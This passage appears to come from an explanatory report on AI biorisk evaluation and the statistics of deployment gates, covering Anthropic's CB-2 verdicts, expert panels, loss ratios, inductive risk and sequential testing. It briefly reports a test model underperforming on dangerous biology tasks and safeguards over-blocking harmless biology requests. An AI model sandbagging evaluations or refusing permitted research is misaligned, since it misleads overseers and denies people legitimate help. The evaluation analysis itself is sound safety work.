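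Experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence also worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped them. On their scale, 0 means nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

| Evidence | Benchmark or scale | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences, eight attempts | 75th percentile of the 57 people | Above it |
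| Predicting RNA measurements, eight attempts | 75th percentile of the 57 people | Above it, and above the 90th percentile |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble, eight attempts | Simple use of a specialised protein model | Above it |
| Help to biology experts | 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |
| Help to chemistry experts | 0 to 4 | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 |

Anthropic assumes that a model with the underlying abilities would score high on the automated tests, but that a high score doesn't show a model has them. Low scores would therefore have been strong evidence that the model was below CB-2. Because the model scored high, the company relied on human judgement to decide whether it had reached CB-2.

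The small number of attempts matters more for estimating rare successes than for estimating averages. One of the eight prediction attempts beat every human participant, and the 95% interval for the rate of such results is 0.3% to 53%. If the true rate were one in eight, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one such result, but would need laboratory measurements to identify it.

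No expert rated the model at 4, and none had given that rating to an earlier model. The experts thought most of the plans they had developed with Mythos 5.1 were feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers. This contrast supports Anthropic's conclusion, since a model that could replace a leading specialist should depend less on what its user already knows. But the groups were small and differed in more than expertise.

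A planning exercise provided contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although the specialists kept a modest advantage.

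That exercise was too small to detect a difference by ranking the teams. Even if the two specialist teams had placed first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The exercise also had no comparison teams working without the model, only the opinion of seven of nine participants that the task would have been impossible without it. The similar scores could therefore mean that the model brought the other teams up to the specialists' level, or that the graders would have scored both groups similarly anyway.

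### An argument from missing abilities

Anthropic based its conclusion on four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it.
- It showed poor strategic judgement, accepting the user's framing and offering over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misreported what scientific papers had found.
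- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and made plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space.

The argument assumes that CB-2 requires certain abilities and that the model lacks them, and either assumption could be wrong. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the model cannot produce new ideas and 90% sure that CB-2 requires this ability. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that the model crosses the threshold is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Four arguments of this strength, with independent doubts, would lower the limit to 0.19⁴, or about 0.13%. But the evidence for the four weaknesses Anthropic cites in the model came largely from the same exercises and the same group of experts. If one flaw in those exercises could have produced all four findings, the limit could stay close to 19%.

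The red teams' results may be flawed because they generally used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals so that it would help with dangerous requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version, although it saw similar ones in the final model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence. The earlier version also occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Both problems would make a false pass more likely.

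It is also uncertain whether all four abilities are necessary. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would presumably include competent scientists even if it had no world-leading ones. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Such a team might therefore notice when the model misread a paper or proposed an impractical laboratory plan, and those two weaknesses would slow the team down more than stop it. The conclusion depends mainly on the other two abilities, new ideas and good strategic judgement, which are harder to replace because they are what the team would want from a leading specialist.

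### What the three schools would need

An evidentialist would need to know how probable these expert ratings were if the model had crossed CB-2 and how probable if it had not. Suppose, for illustration, that eight experts rated the model and that a model below CB-2 would never receive a 4. If half of all experts would give a 4 to a model above CB-2, eight ratings without a 4 favour the conclusion that the model is below CB-2 by 2⁸ to 1, or 256 to 1. If only one expert in ten would do so, the ratio is 2.3 to 1, and nobody has measured the actual proportion.

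No AI model is known to have crossed CB-2, so there is no obvious positive control. As a partial substitute, Anthropic could ask a world-leading expert to answer some of the questions through the same chat window, without telling the reviewers which answers came from a person. If reviewers seldom gave the expert a 4, they might also fail to recognise a model of similar ability.

The error-control school would want a rule, set in advance, for which results count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic set benchmarks for its automated tests, but it published no such rule for the expert evidence or for combining all the evidence into a verdict. Without one, nobody can calculate how often the process would pass a dangerous model or how severely it tested the conclusion. Under a rule that declared the threshold crossed if any of eight experts gave a 4, a model that 10% of experts would rate 4 would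 pass 43% of the time. If none of the eight gave a 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of experts who would give one would be 31%.

Anthropic's argument contains something like a Bayesian prior. The company had already judged the previous model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2, and it found only modest gains since then. But this starting point was less secure than it appears, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, described that judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

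Suppose the prior probability that Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold was 10%, and that the process always clears models that don't cross it. If the process would also clear half of the models that do, the finding lowers the probability to 5.3%. If it would clear only one in ten of them, the finding lowers the probability to 1.1%. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right in both cases, but the probability that it is wrong is almost five times as high in the first.

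### Outside criticism, and the next version

Outside reviewers who assessed the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They mainly criticized the verdict for depending too heavily on the subjective ratings of a small panel, possibly fewer than ten experts, of whom only three covered chemistry. Adding experts would reduce the effect of any one person's opinion, which matters when ratings range from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist. It would not fix a weakness in the exercise itself, such as the use of an earlier version of the model.

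The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in the RNA test. The people had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50, for each attempt. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. In a separate condition, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model, and it improved on every measure. More time and tokens might therefore have brought its average closer to the best human score, Anthropic's higher benchmark. But the verdict did not rest on a low score in this test, so under-elicitation would weaken it more in the red-team exercises, where the disqualifying weaknesses appeared.

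Their third complaint was that no independent organisation had assessed the chemical and biological risk. Outside bodies built tests, ran the planning exercise and supplied experts, but Anthropic made the final judgement. For the risk that AI automates AI research, by contrast, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access and reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own. Independent checks may be harder to arrange in biology. SecureBio, which also developed some of Anthropic's tests, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that there is little infrastructure for making such decisions deliberately, and that biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than cyber ones.

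The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses some of these complaints. Developers who sign it commit to evaluations that are scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and to elicitation at least as good as realistic attackers could manage. For models with systemic risk, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators. The Code does not set a maximum rate of false passes. Anthropic says it engages external evaluators under its framework for complying with the Code.

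Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from new planning exercises with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with another model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made errors in identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

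Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that the method will give advance warning when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses. The new results make the verdict on 5.2 plausible, but they don't show what number would have triggered the threshold. The model's measured usefulness is also rising while the verdict stays the same.

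### Precautionary classifications

Developers have also treated models as dangerous without proof that they were. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic technical training, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, the stronger protections it had planned for models with that capability. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

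These decisions treat danger as the null hypothesis, so inconclusive results lead to more safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that Anthropic's decision was largely justified. It says existing evaluations are not strong evidence that AI models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the evaluations reveal so little. Anthropic did not claim that its model had passed, and the tests could not have justified that claim.

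Both decisions concerned help to novices. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast on LessWrong, matches OpenAI's High level with the Anthropic threshold behind AI Safety Level 3, and OpenAI's Critical level with Anthropic's older threshold for help to experts developing novel weapons. Anthropic still treats the two kinds of threat differently. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, and applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway. It concludes from the model's weaknesses that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, but admits some uncertainty.

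The practical difference between the labels is smaller than it appears. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biology safeguards than its weaker models, even though it judged both to be below CB-2. Its choice of safeguards therefore depends only partly on its verdict about the threshold. The broader safeguards protect the public if the verdict is wrong, but outsiders cannot predict from the verdict alone which safeguards a model will have.

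Precaution can also block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocks were false positives. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A precautionary classification obstructs less research, and so is easier to maintain, when safeguards can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

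### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic changed its general approach in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for its most serious risks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of that model's system card, says Anthropic now puts less weight on ruling each capability in or out and more on assessing the overall risk. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and when a new model is significantly more capable, it must discuss how that model changes the latest report.

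Anthropic explained that evaluations may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that developers may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". All three schools would recognise this problem, because a binary rule gives opposite labels to models just above and just below a threshold, even though tests can hardly tell them apart. An overall assessment can also take safeguards into account. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary safeguards for a capability, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

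The change makes some decisions more sensible but harder to check. If a company promises to act when a test score reaches some value, an outsider can compare the score with the promise. An outsider can't check an overall judgement that risk is "low" in this way unless the company says what "low" means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned AI as numbered claims with verbal probabilities. One is that severe and widespread misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, two that such misalignment is unlikely and two that it is somewhat unlikely. A reader can examine each claim separately, which is an advantage over a bare verdict. But the four can justify "very unlikely" only if they draw on sufficiently different evidence, and readers may take these phrases to mean quite different probabilities.

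The CB-2 threshold itself also changed during the year. In April, according to *CB Threat Models* (a summary from the same source as *Section 2*), a model would cross it if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. By September, the model had to function as a substitute for scarce expertise, and the definition described the damage only as "catastrophic". The August risk report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes.

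The new definition is harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model that only saves experts time might "significantly help" them, which was the old standard, without replacing a leading specialist, which is the new one. The biology experts' median rating of 2 for Mythos 5.1 describes that kind of help. But a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count. Because of these changes, the negative findings from April to November do not all use the same threshold. This does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to obtain a pass, and the company had already judged Mythos Preview to be below the April version.

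### Intermediate warning levels

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, argues that thresholds such as CB-2 make it too easy for developers to conclude that a model has not crossed them. Developers cannot ethically test whether a model can help develop and use a real weapon from start to finish, so they have only indirect evidence. They need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model crosses the threshold, but can point to one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it doesn't. The post argues that this biases findings towards "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith.

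The logic is sound when the model cannot do a necessary step, because the whole chain then fails however well the model does the other steps. The bias comes from treating an uncertain step as missing. If an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the model can do each of five necessary steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all five is 33%. She could honestly say that the model probably does not cross the threshold, but a one-in-three chance of a catastrophic capability would hardly justify treating the model as safe.

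The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding earlier warning levels for particular bottlenecks. A developer would commit in advance to extra safeguards when, for example, people using the model complete a task faster by a set amount, or experts have to correct the model less often. Partial evidence would then count towards action, and a developer that declined to act would have to explain why. The post doesn't specify the levels, which is the hardest part. Harmless improvements will trigger restrictions on useful research if the levels are too low, and the levels won't constrain the developer at all if it chooses them after seeing the results.

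Recent evaluations already produce some suitable measurements. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the developer had set a warning level of, say, ten days, only Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded it. Such a rule would still need a margin for error, because the figures are estimates and the two models may not have faced the same tasks.

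Other tests could replace some of the expert judgement about new ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two exploratory tests by OpenAI. The first uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well a model estimates the likelihood that an experiment will support a biological hypothesis. In the second, the model develops new methods in computational biology, and OpenAI scores their accuracy and novelty separately. With only 21 results, the first test is too small to measure a model's ability precisely, but developers can scale up the approach and repeat it on every new model. They could set a warning level for each score before testing, then check how often models already judged safe would exceed it.

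## Setting the pass mark for a deployment gate

After 300 clean trials, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The trials give a likelihood ratio of 20.4, an error rate of 4.9% and, for someone who began with even odds, a posterior probability of 4.7%. None of these figures includes the consequences of a wrong decision, so none of them can settle it. Whoever sets the pass mark (the result a gate requires for release) has to combine them with a judgement about how bad those consequences would be.

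### The loss ratio

The loss ratio, *L*, is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly holding back a safe one. Kaur derives a release rule from it by comparing the expected cost of each choice. If a needless hold costs 1 unit, releasing the model costs *L* if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Holding it costs 1 if it is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. Releasing is therefore no worse than holding when

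P(dangerous) × *L* ≤ P(safe).

Dividing both sides by *L* and by P(safe) turns this into a rule about odds:

posterior odds of danger ≤ 1/*L*.

Suppose *L* is 100 and the evaluator considers it equally likely beforehand that the model succeeds in 1% of trials or in none. After 300 clean trials, the expected loss is 4.7 units from releasing the model and 0.95 from holding it, so she should hold it. The model would still pass a 5% error-control test on the same data. If *L* is 10, the expected loss from release falls to 0.47 units and she should release it.

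Since the posterior odds are the prior odds divided by the likelihood ratio in favour of safety, that ratio has to be at least *L* times the prior odds. This gives the number of clean trials needed:

| Loss ratio | Prior probability of danger 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 230 | 448 |
| 100 | 240 | 459 | 677 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 688 | 906 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds about 229 trials. These figures assume that a safe model never succeeds. If a safe model succeeds in 0.1% of trials, the middle entry rises from 459 to 509. Kaur's figure for *L* = 100 and even odds is 915, because Kaur compares success rates of 1% and 0.5%. The rule therefore has to state which success rate counts as safe.

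An evaluator can also work backwards from a gate to the loss ratio it implies. Someone with even prior odds who releases a model after 300 clean trials is treating a dangerous release as at most about 20 times as bad as a needless hold. If their prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%, that limit rises to 184. A developer that adopts a 5% error rate because it is customary is also making an unstated judgement about this ratio.

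### Both errors on one curve

A deployment gate can work like acceptance sampling in factories, where an inspector tests *n* items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most *c* are defective. For an AI model, successes at the dangerous task take the place of defects. The operating characteristic curve for a given *n* and *c* shows the probability of a pass at each true success rate. At dangerous rates, this probability is the chance of a false pass. At safe rates, 100% minus this probability is the chance of a false alarm.

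These three plans have almost the same 5% chance of passing a model at a 1% threshold:

| True success rate | 299 trials, no successes allowed | 473 trials, one allowed | 628 trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The first plan stops 26% of models whose true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, while the second stops about 8%. Whether that improvement is worth 174 more trials depends on how much a needless hold costs. If each trial cost $50 and the model's true rate were 0.1%, the second plan would be better whenever a needless hold cost more than about $49,000, which is very little for a major release.

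To choose a plan, the evaluator picks a dangerous rate and a safe rate, then sets the largest acceptable chance of passing a model at the dangerous rate and of failing one at the safe rate. If she allows a 5% chance of passing a model with a rate of 1% and a 10% chance of failing one with a rate of 0.1%, she gets the 473-trial plan. If she raises the safe rate to 0.5% and keeps the same error limits, she needs about 2,550 trials, and a model can pass with up to 17 successes.

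A plan that allows some successes is suitable for testing the claim that a capability is rare, but not the claim that it is absent, because one genuine success refutes that claim. Some developers would also find it hard to defend releasing a model that had done the dangerous task even once, however good the plan's error rates were.

### A required strength of evidence

The 473-trial plan gives the same verdict for no successes and one success, although no successes favour a rate of 0.1% over 1% by 72 to 1 and one success does so by only 7 to 1. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 10, a Bayesian comparing those two rates would release the model after no successes and hold it after one.

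A gate can preserve this difference by fixing the likelihood ratio it requires. Suppose a regulator announces, before testing, that the evidence must favour a rate of zero over a rate of 1% by at least 100 to 1. A developer can meet this standard with 459 clean trials. People with different priors can then each work out what a pass means to them:

| Prior probability of danger | Probability of danger after a pass | Largest loss ratio at which release is justified |
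|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 900 |
| 50% | 0.99% | 100 |
| 90% | 8.3% | 11 |

The same requirement limits false passes, because a model with a rate of 1% has at most a one-in-100 chance of producing evidence that misleading. For a gate that allows no successes, the required likelihood ratio is 1/α, so the Bayesian and error-control pass marks agree when

α = 1 / (*L* × prior odds).

Neyman and Pearson left the choice of α to the investigator. This formula gives her one way to choose it, if she is willing to state a prior.

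### Is choosing a pass mark a value judgement?

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

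One reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and that accepting it also requires a value judgement.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but too low to justify giving it to children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore fail either the vet or the doctor. Using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey responded to Rudner's answer by holding that scientists should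 not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that this was a serious difficulty for his view. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, likewise argues that an idealised Bayesian scientist can avoid such value judgements.

A developer may face several decisions like Jeffrey's about the same model, such as whether to give it to a few vetted users, whether to offer it to the public with monitoring, and whether to publish the weights. Each decision has a different loss ratio, so "the model did not cross the threshold" cannot be the right summary for all of them. Evaluators would help the developer more by reporting the likelihood ratio.

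Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue more broadly against Rudner's conclusion. They claim that scientists have good reasons internal to science for their standards of evidence, and that bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. But they separate what science should accept from how people should act. A deployment gate is a decision about how to act, so even if they are right about science, somebody still has to judge how bad each error would be.

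Uygun Tunç and Tunç also discuss an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which toxicologists study whether dioxin causes cancer. A looser standard of evidence risks needless regulation, while a stricter one risks people's health. They point out that this dilemma arises because the studies are too small to settle the question, and larger ones cost more. Automated AI trials are often cheap, which can make the dispute about values less important. People who start with even odds but disagree about whether *L* is 10 or 1,000 would all accept 688 clean trials, provided they trust the test.

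### Who should choose it

A developer bears most of the commercial cost of a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose the loss ratio for society is 100, and the developer expects to bear the full cost of delay but only a tenth of the harm. Its private loss ratio is then 10. With even prior odds, it would release the model after 300 clean trials, although the public interest requires 459.

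Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set acceptable levels of risk, but want companies to set them where regulators have not. In either case, they want the levels set before the risk is estimated, because a company that has already seen its estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. They acknowledge that a fixed limit also creates an incentive to produce a low estimate.

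*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

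Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want the public to have a larger role in deciding what risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. In one developer's case, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

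Regulators would still have to choose a number, and the numbers used in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators may be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a disaster than for delaying a useful model. They may also know less about the model than the developer does, although they often know more about potential attackers.

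A regulator can set the rule's danger threshold and loss ratio after public consultation, because these concern harm to other people. The developer can run the trials and report the likelihood ratio. Setting the prior requires knowledge from both the regulator and the developer, and an independent evaluator is better placed to do it than a developer that wants to release the model.

### A gate with three outcomes

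A gate that can only release or hold a model must count an inconclusive result as either a pass or a fail. In the running example, tests at the 5% level reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous after no successes, and the hypothesis that it is safe after seven or more. One to six successes are inconclusive. A model exactly at the 1% threshold has a 92% chance of an inconclusive result, so its release depends mostly on the gate's default. Releasing by default lets through 97% of such models, compared with 4.9% when the default is to hold.

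Nuclear regulation in the UK has a middle zone of this kind. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

An AI gate can use safeguards as its middle outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm a dangerous model would do, and that blocking legitimate uses of a safe model costs a fifth as much as holding it back. With a loss ratio of 100, the costs are:

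| Decision | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hold | 0 | 1 |

Releasing with safeguards is better than holding when the posterior odds of danger are below 0.08. Releasing without them is better still when the odds are below 0.0022. For an evaluator with even prior odds, the gate is then:

| Clean trials | Decision |
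|---|---|
| Fewer than 252 | Hold |
| 252 to 607 | Release with safeguards |
| 608 or more | Release |

The 300 clean trials are now enough to justify a release with safeguards. Unrestricted release needs more than the 459 trials required in the two-outcome gate, because the main alternative is now a release with safeguards, which sacrifices less than a hold. The thresholds also depend heavily on how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, even a release with safeguards would require 412 clean trials, and the model with 300 would be held.

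The developer should publish these boundaries before testing, along with a default for results the table does not cover, such as a run with one disputed success. The default should be to treat the model as dangerous until someone resolves the doubt. Otherwise, a developer could gain by leaving a result unclear.

OpenAI has followed a default like this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that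 did not yet meet the new controls. But OpenAI relies on an overall judgement of the evidence and has not published numerical boundaries for the inconclusive zone.

### When nobody agrees on a prior or a loss

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases where nobody can justify a prior. For each possible policy, the evaluator works out the expected loss if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, and notes the larger of the two. She then chooses the policy for which this figure is smallest. With 300 trials and a loss ratio of 100, the figures are:

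| Policy | Expected loss if dangerous | Expected loss if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 100 | 0 |
| Release if all trials are clean | 4.9 | 0 |
| Always hold | 0 | 1 |

With 300 trials, minimax selects "always hold", so running the trials would be pointless. With 459 trials, the second policy's largest expected loss falls from 4.9 to 0.99, and minimax selects that policy instead. Among these three policies, minimax gives the same answer as the Bayesian rule with even prior odds. Wald's full theory also allows policies that decide partly at random. With 300 trials, releasing a random 17% of the models with clean results would reduce the largest expected loss from 1 to 0.83, but few regulators would let chance decide a deployment.

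Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, because its user acts as if Nature were an opponent who had chosen the worst possible prior. He thought it too cautious as a general rule but right on some occasions, and regretted that nobody had explained which ones. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights may be one such occasion, because the developer can end a delay later but cannot undo the release.

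Minimax removes the prior but still requires a loss ratio. A precautionary rule requires neither. Under it, the developer holds the model until the evidence puts the risk below a fixed limit, regardless of the losses from delay. A gate with danger as the null hypothesis is a mild version of this rule. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further and makes the acceptable probability of an accident a hundred times lower when the number of deaths is ten times higher. If an AI regulator applied the same scale to a 1% threshold, a harm with ten times as many victims would have a threshold of 0.01%, and the number of clean trials required would rise from 299 to 29,956. The strictest version would hold every model forever, because it requires proof that the danger is absent, which no number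 of trials can give.

People who disagree about the prior and the loss ratio can often agree on ranges for them. Engineers who plan for floods and climate change sometimes test each option against many plausible futures, a method that Ziosi and colleagues describe as largely untested for frontier AI. The parties might agree that the prior lies between 10% and 50% and the loss ratio between 10 and 100. The most lenient combination requires 11 clean trials and the strictest requires 459. With 459 or more, everyone in the range would release the model, and with 10 or fewer, everyone would hold it. Any number in between, including the running example's 300, is inconclusive, and the default applies.

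### A test that may be blind

More trials can satisfy any of these loss ratios only if the test can find the capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it cannot. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety then stays below 5, as calculated earlier. With even prior odds, the posterior odds of danger stay above 0.2. A loss ratio of 100 requires them to be 0.01 or lower, so no number of clean trials can justify release on that test alone.

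If the prior odds of danger are even, a model can satisfy the rule only if the chance of a blind test is below 1%. If that chance were 0.5%, 527 clean trials would be enough. The developer could instead use other evidence to lower the prior. With a 20% chance of a blind test and 300 clean trials, the model qualifies for release only if the probability of danger was about 4% or less before the trials.

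Releasing with safeguards is easier to justify, but the safeguards in the earlier example are too weak. After 300 clean trials on this test, the posterior odds of danger are 0.24, three times the limit of 0.08. The safeguards would have to prevent about 97% of the harm instead of 90%, and the developer would need separate evidence that they do.

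## Staged testing, several hazards and repeated releases

The 300-trial gate assumes that an evaluator fixes the number of trials, runs them all and then looks at the result. In practice, evaluators see results as they arrive, test each model for several hazards and retest each new version. Running every trial can also be expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five attempts per item, which requires a million calls to one model. But stopping early and testing repeatedly both change a gate's error rate.

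### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it is large or small enough. Suppose she compares a safe success rate of 0.1% with a dangerous one of 1%, and will accept 5% false passes and 10% false alarms. Each failed trial multiplies the ratio in favour of safety by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success multiplies it by 0.1. Wald's boundaries are:

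- pass the model when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18;
- fail it when the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105.

The ratio reaches 18 after 320 trials with no successes. One success divides it by ten, and restoring it takes about 254 more trials without a success.

| Successes so far | Model fails if the latest success comes by trial | Model passes at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 320 |
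| 1 | 6 | 575 |
| 2 | 262 | 831 |
| 3 | 517 | 1,086 |

The fixed plan with the same error limits takes 473 trials and allows one success. Wald's test takes 320 trials for a model that never succeeds, which is 32% fewer. It takes about 390 trials on average for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and about 210 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% for models without the capability.

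Wald's boundaries are approximations. In this example, the exact false-pass rate is 5.3%, slightly over the 5% limit, and the exact false-alarm rate is only 4.2%. An evaluator who needs a strict 5% limit on false passes can raise the upper boundary from 18 to 20, which a clean run reaches after 332 trials.

Sequential testing cannot make a clean run much shorter than 299 trials. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of clean trials that any valid procedure needs, including one that adapts to its results. For a single task with a 1% threshold and a 5% false-pass rate, the bound is an average of 298.1 clean trials. The bound exists because a model that succeeds in 1% of trials produces n clean trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, and no analysis can distinguish that record from a safer model's identical one.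 Wald's test therefore saves trials only compared with plans that allow a success.

Some software instead stops testing once its estimate is precise enough. Pilditch, of the UK's AI Security Institute, built a tool that stops when a Bayesian credible interval becomes narrower than a chosen width. In nine demonstrations with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials with little change in the scores. This rule is risky when successes are rare, because the interval narrows quickly when a model keeps failing. With a uniform prior, a single task and a target width of five percentage points, a 97% interval is narrow enough after 68 trials without a success. A model with a true success rate of 1% would produce such a run half the time.

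Pilditch's tool therefore treats the interval as five times wider when estimated performance is below 1%. In the simple example, this raises the requirement to 348 clean trials. None of the nine demonstrations triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the evaluator to follow boundaries she set in advance, but in practice she may stop because she runs out of time or money. Statisticians including Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Peter Grünwald and Aaditya Ramdas have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which keep their error rates whatever her reason for stopping. These tests use e-values, the betting winnings described earlier, and update them after every trial. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys the field.

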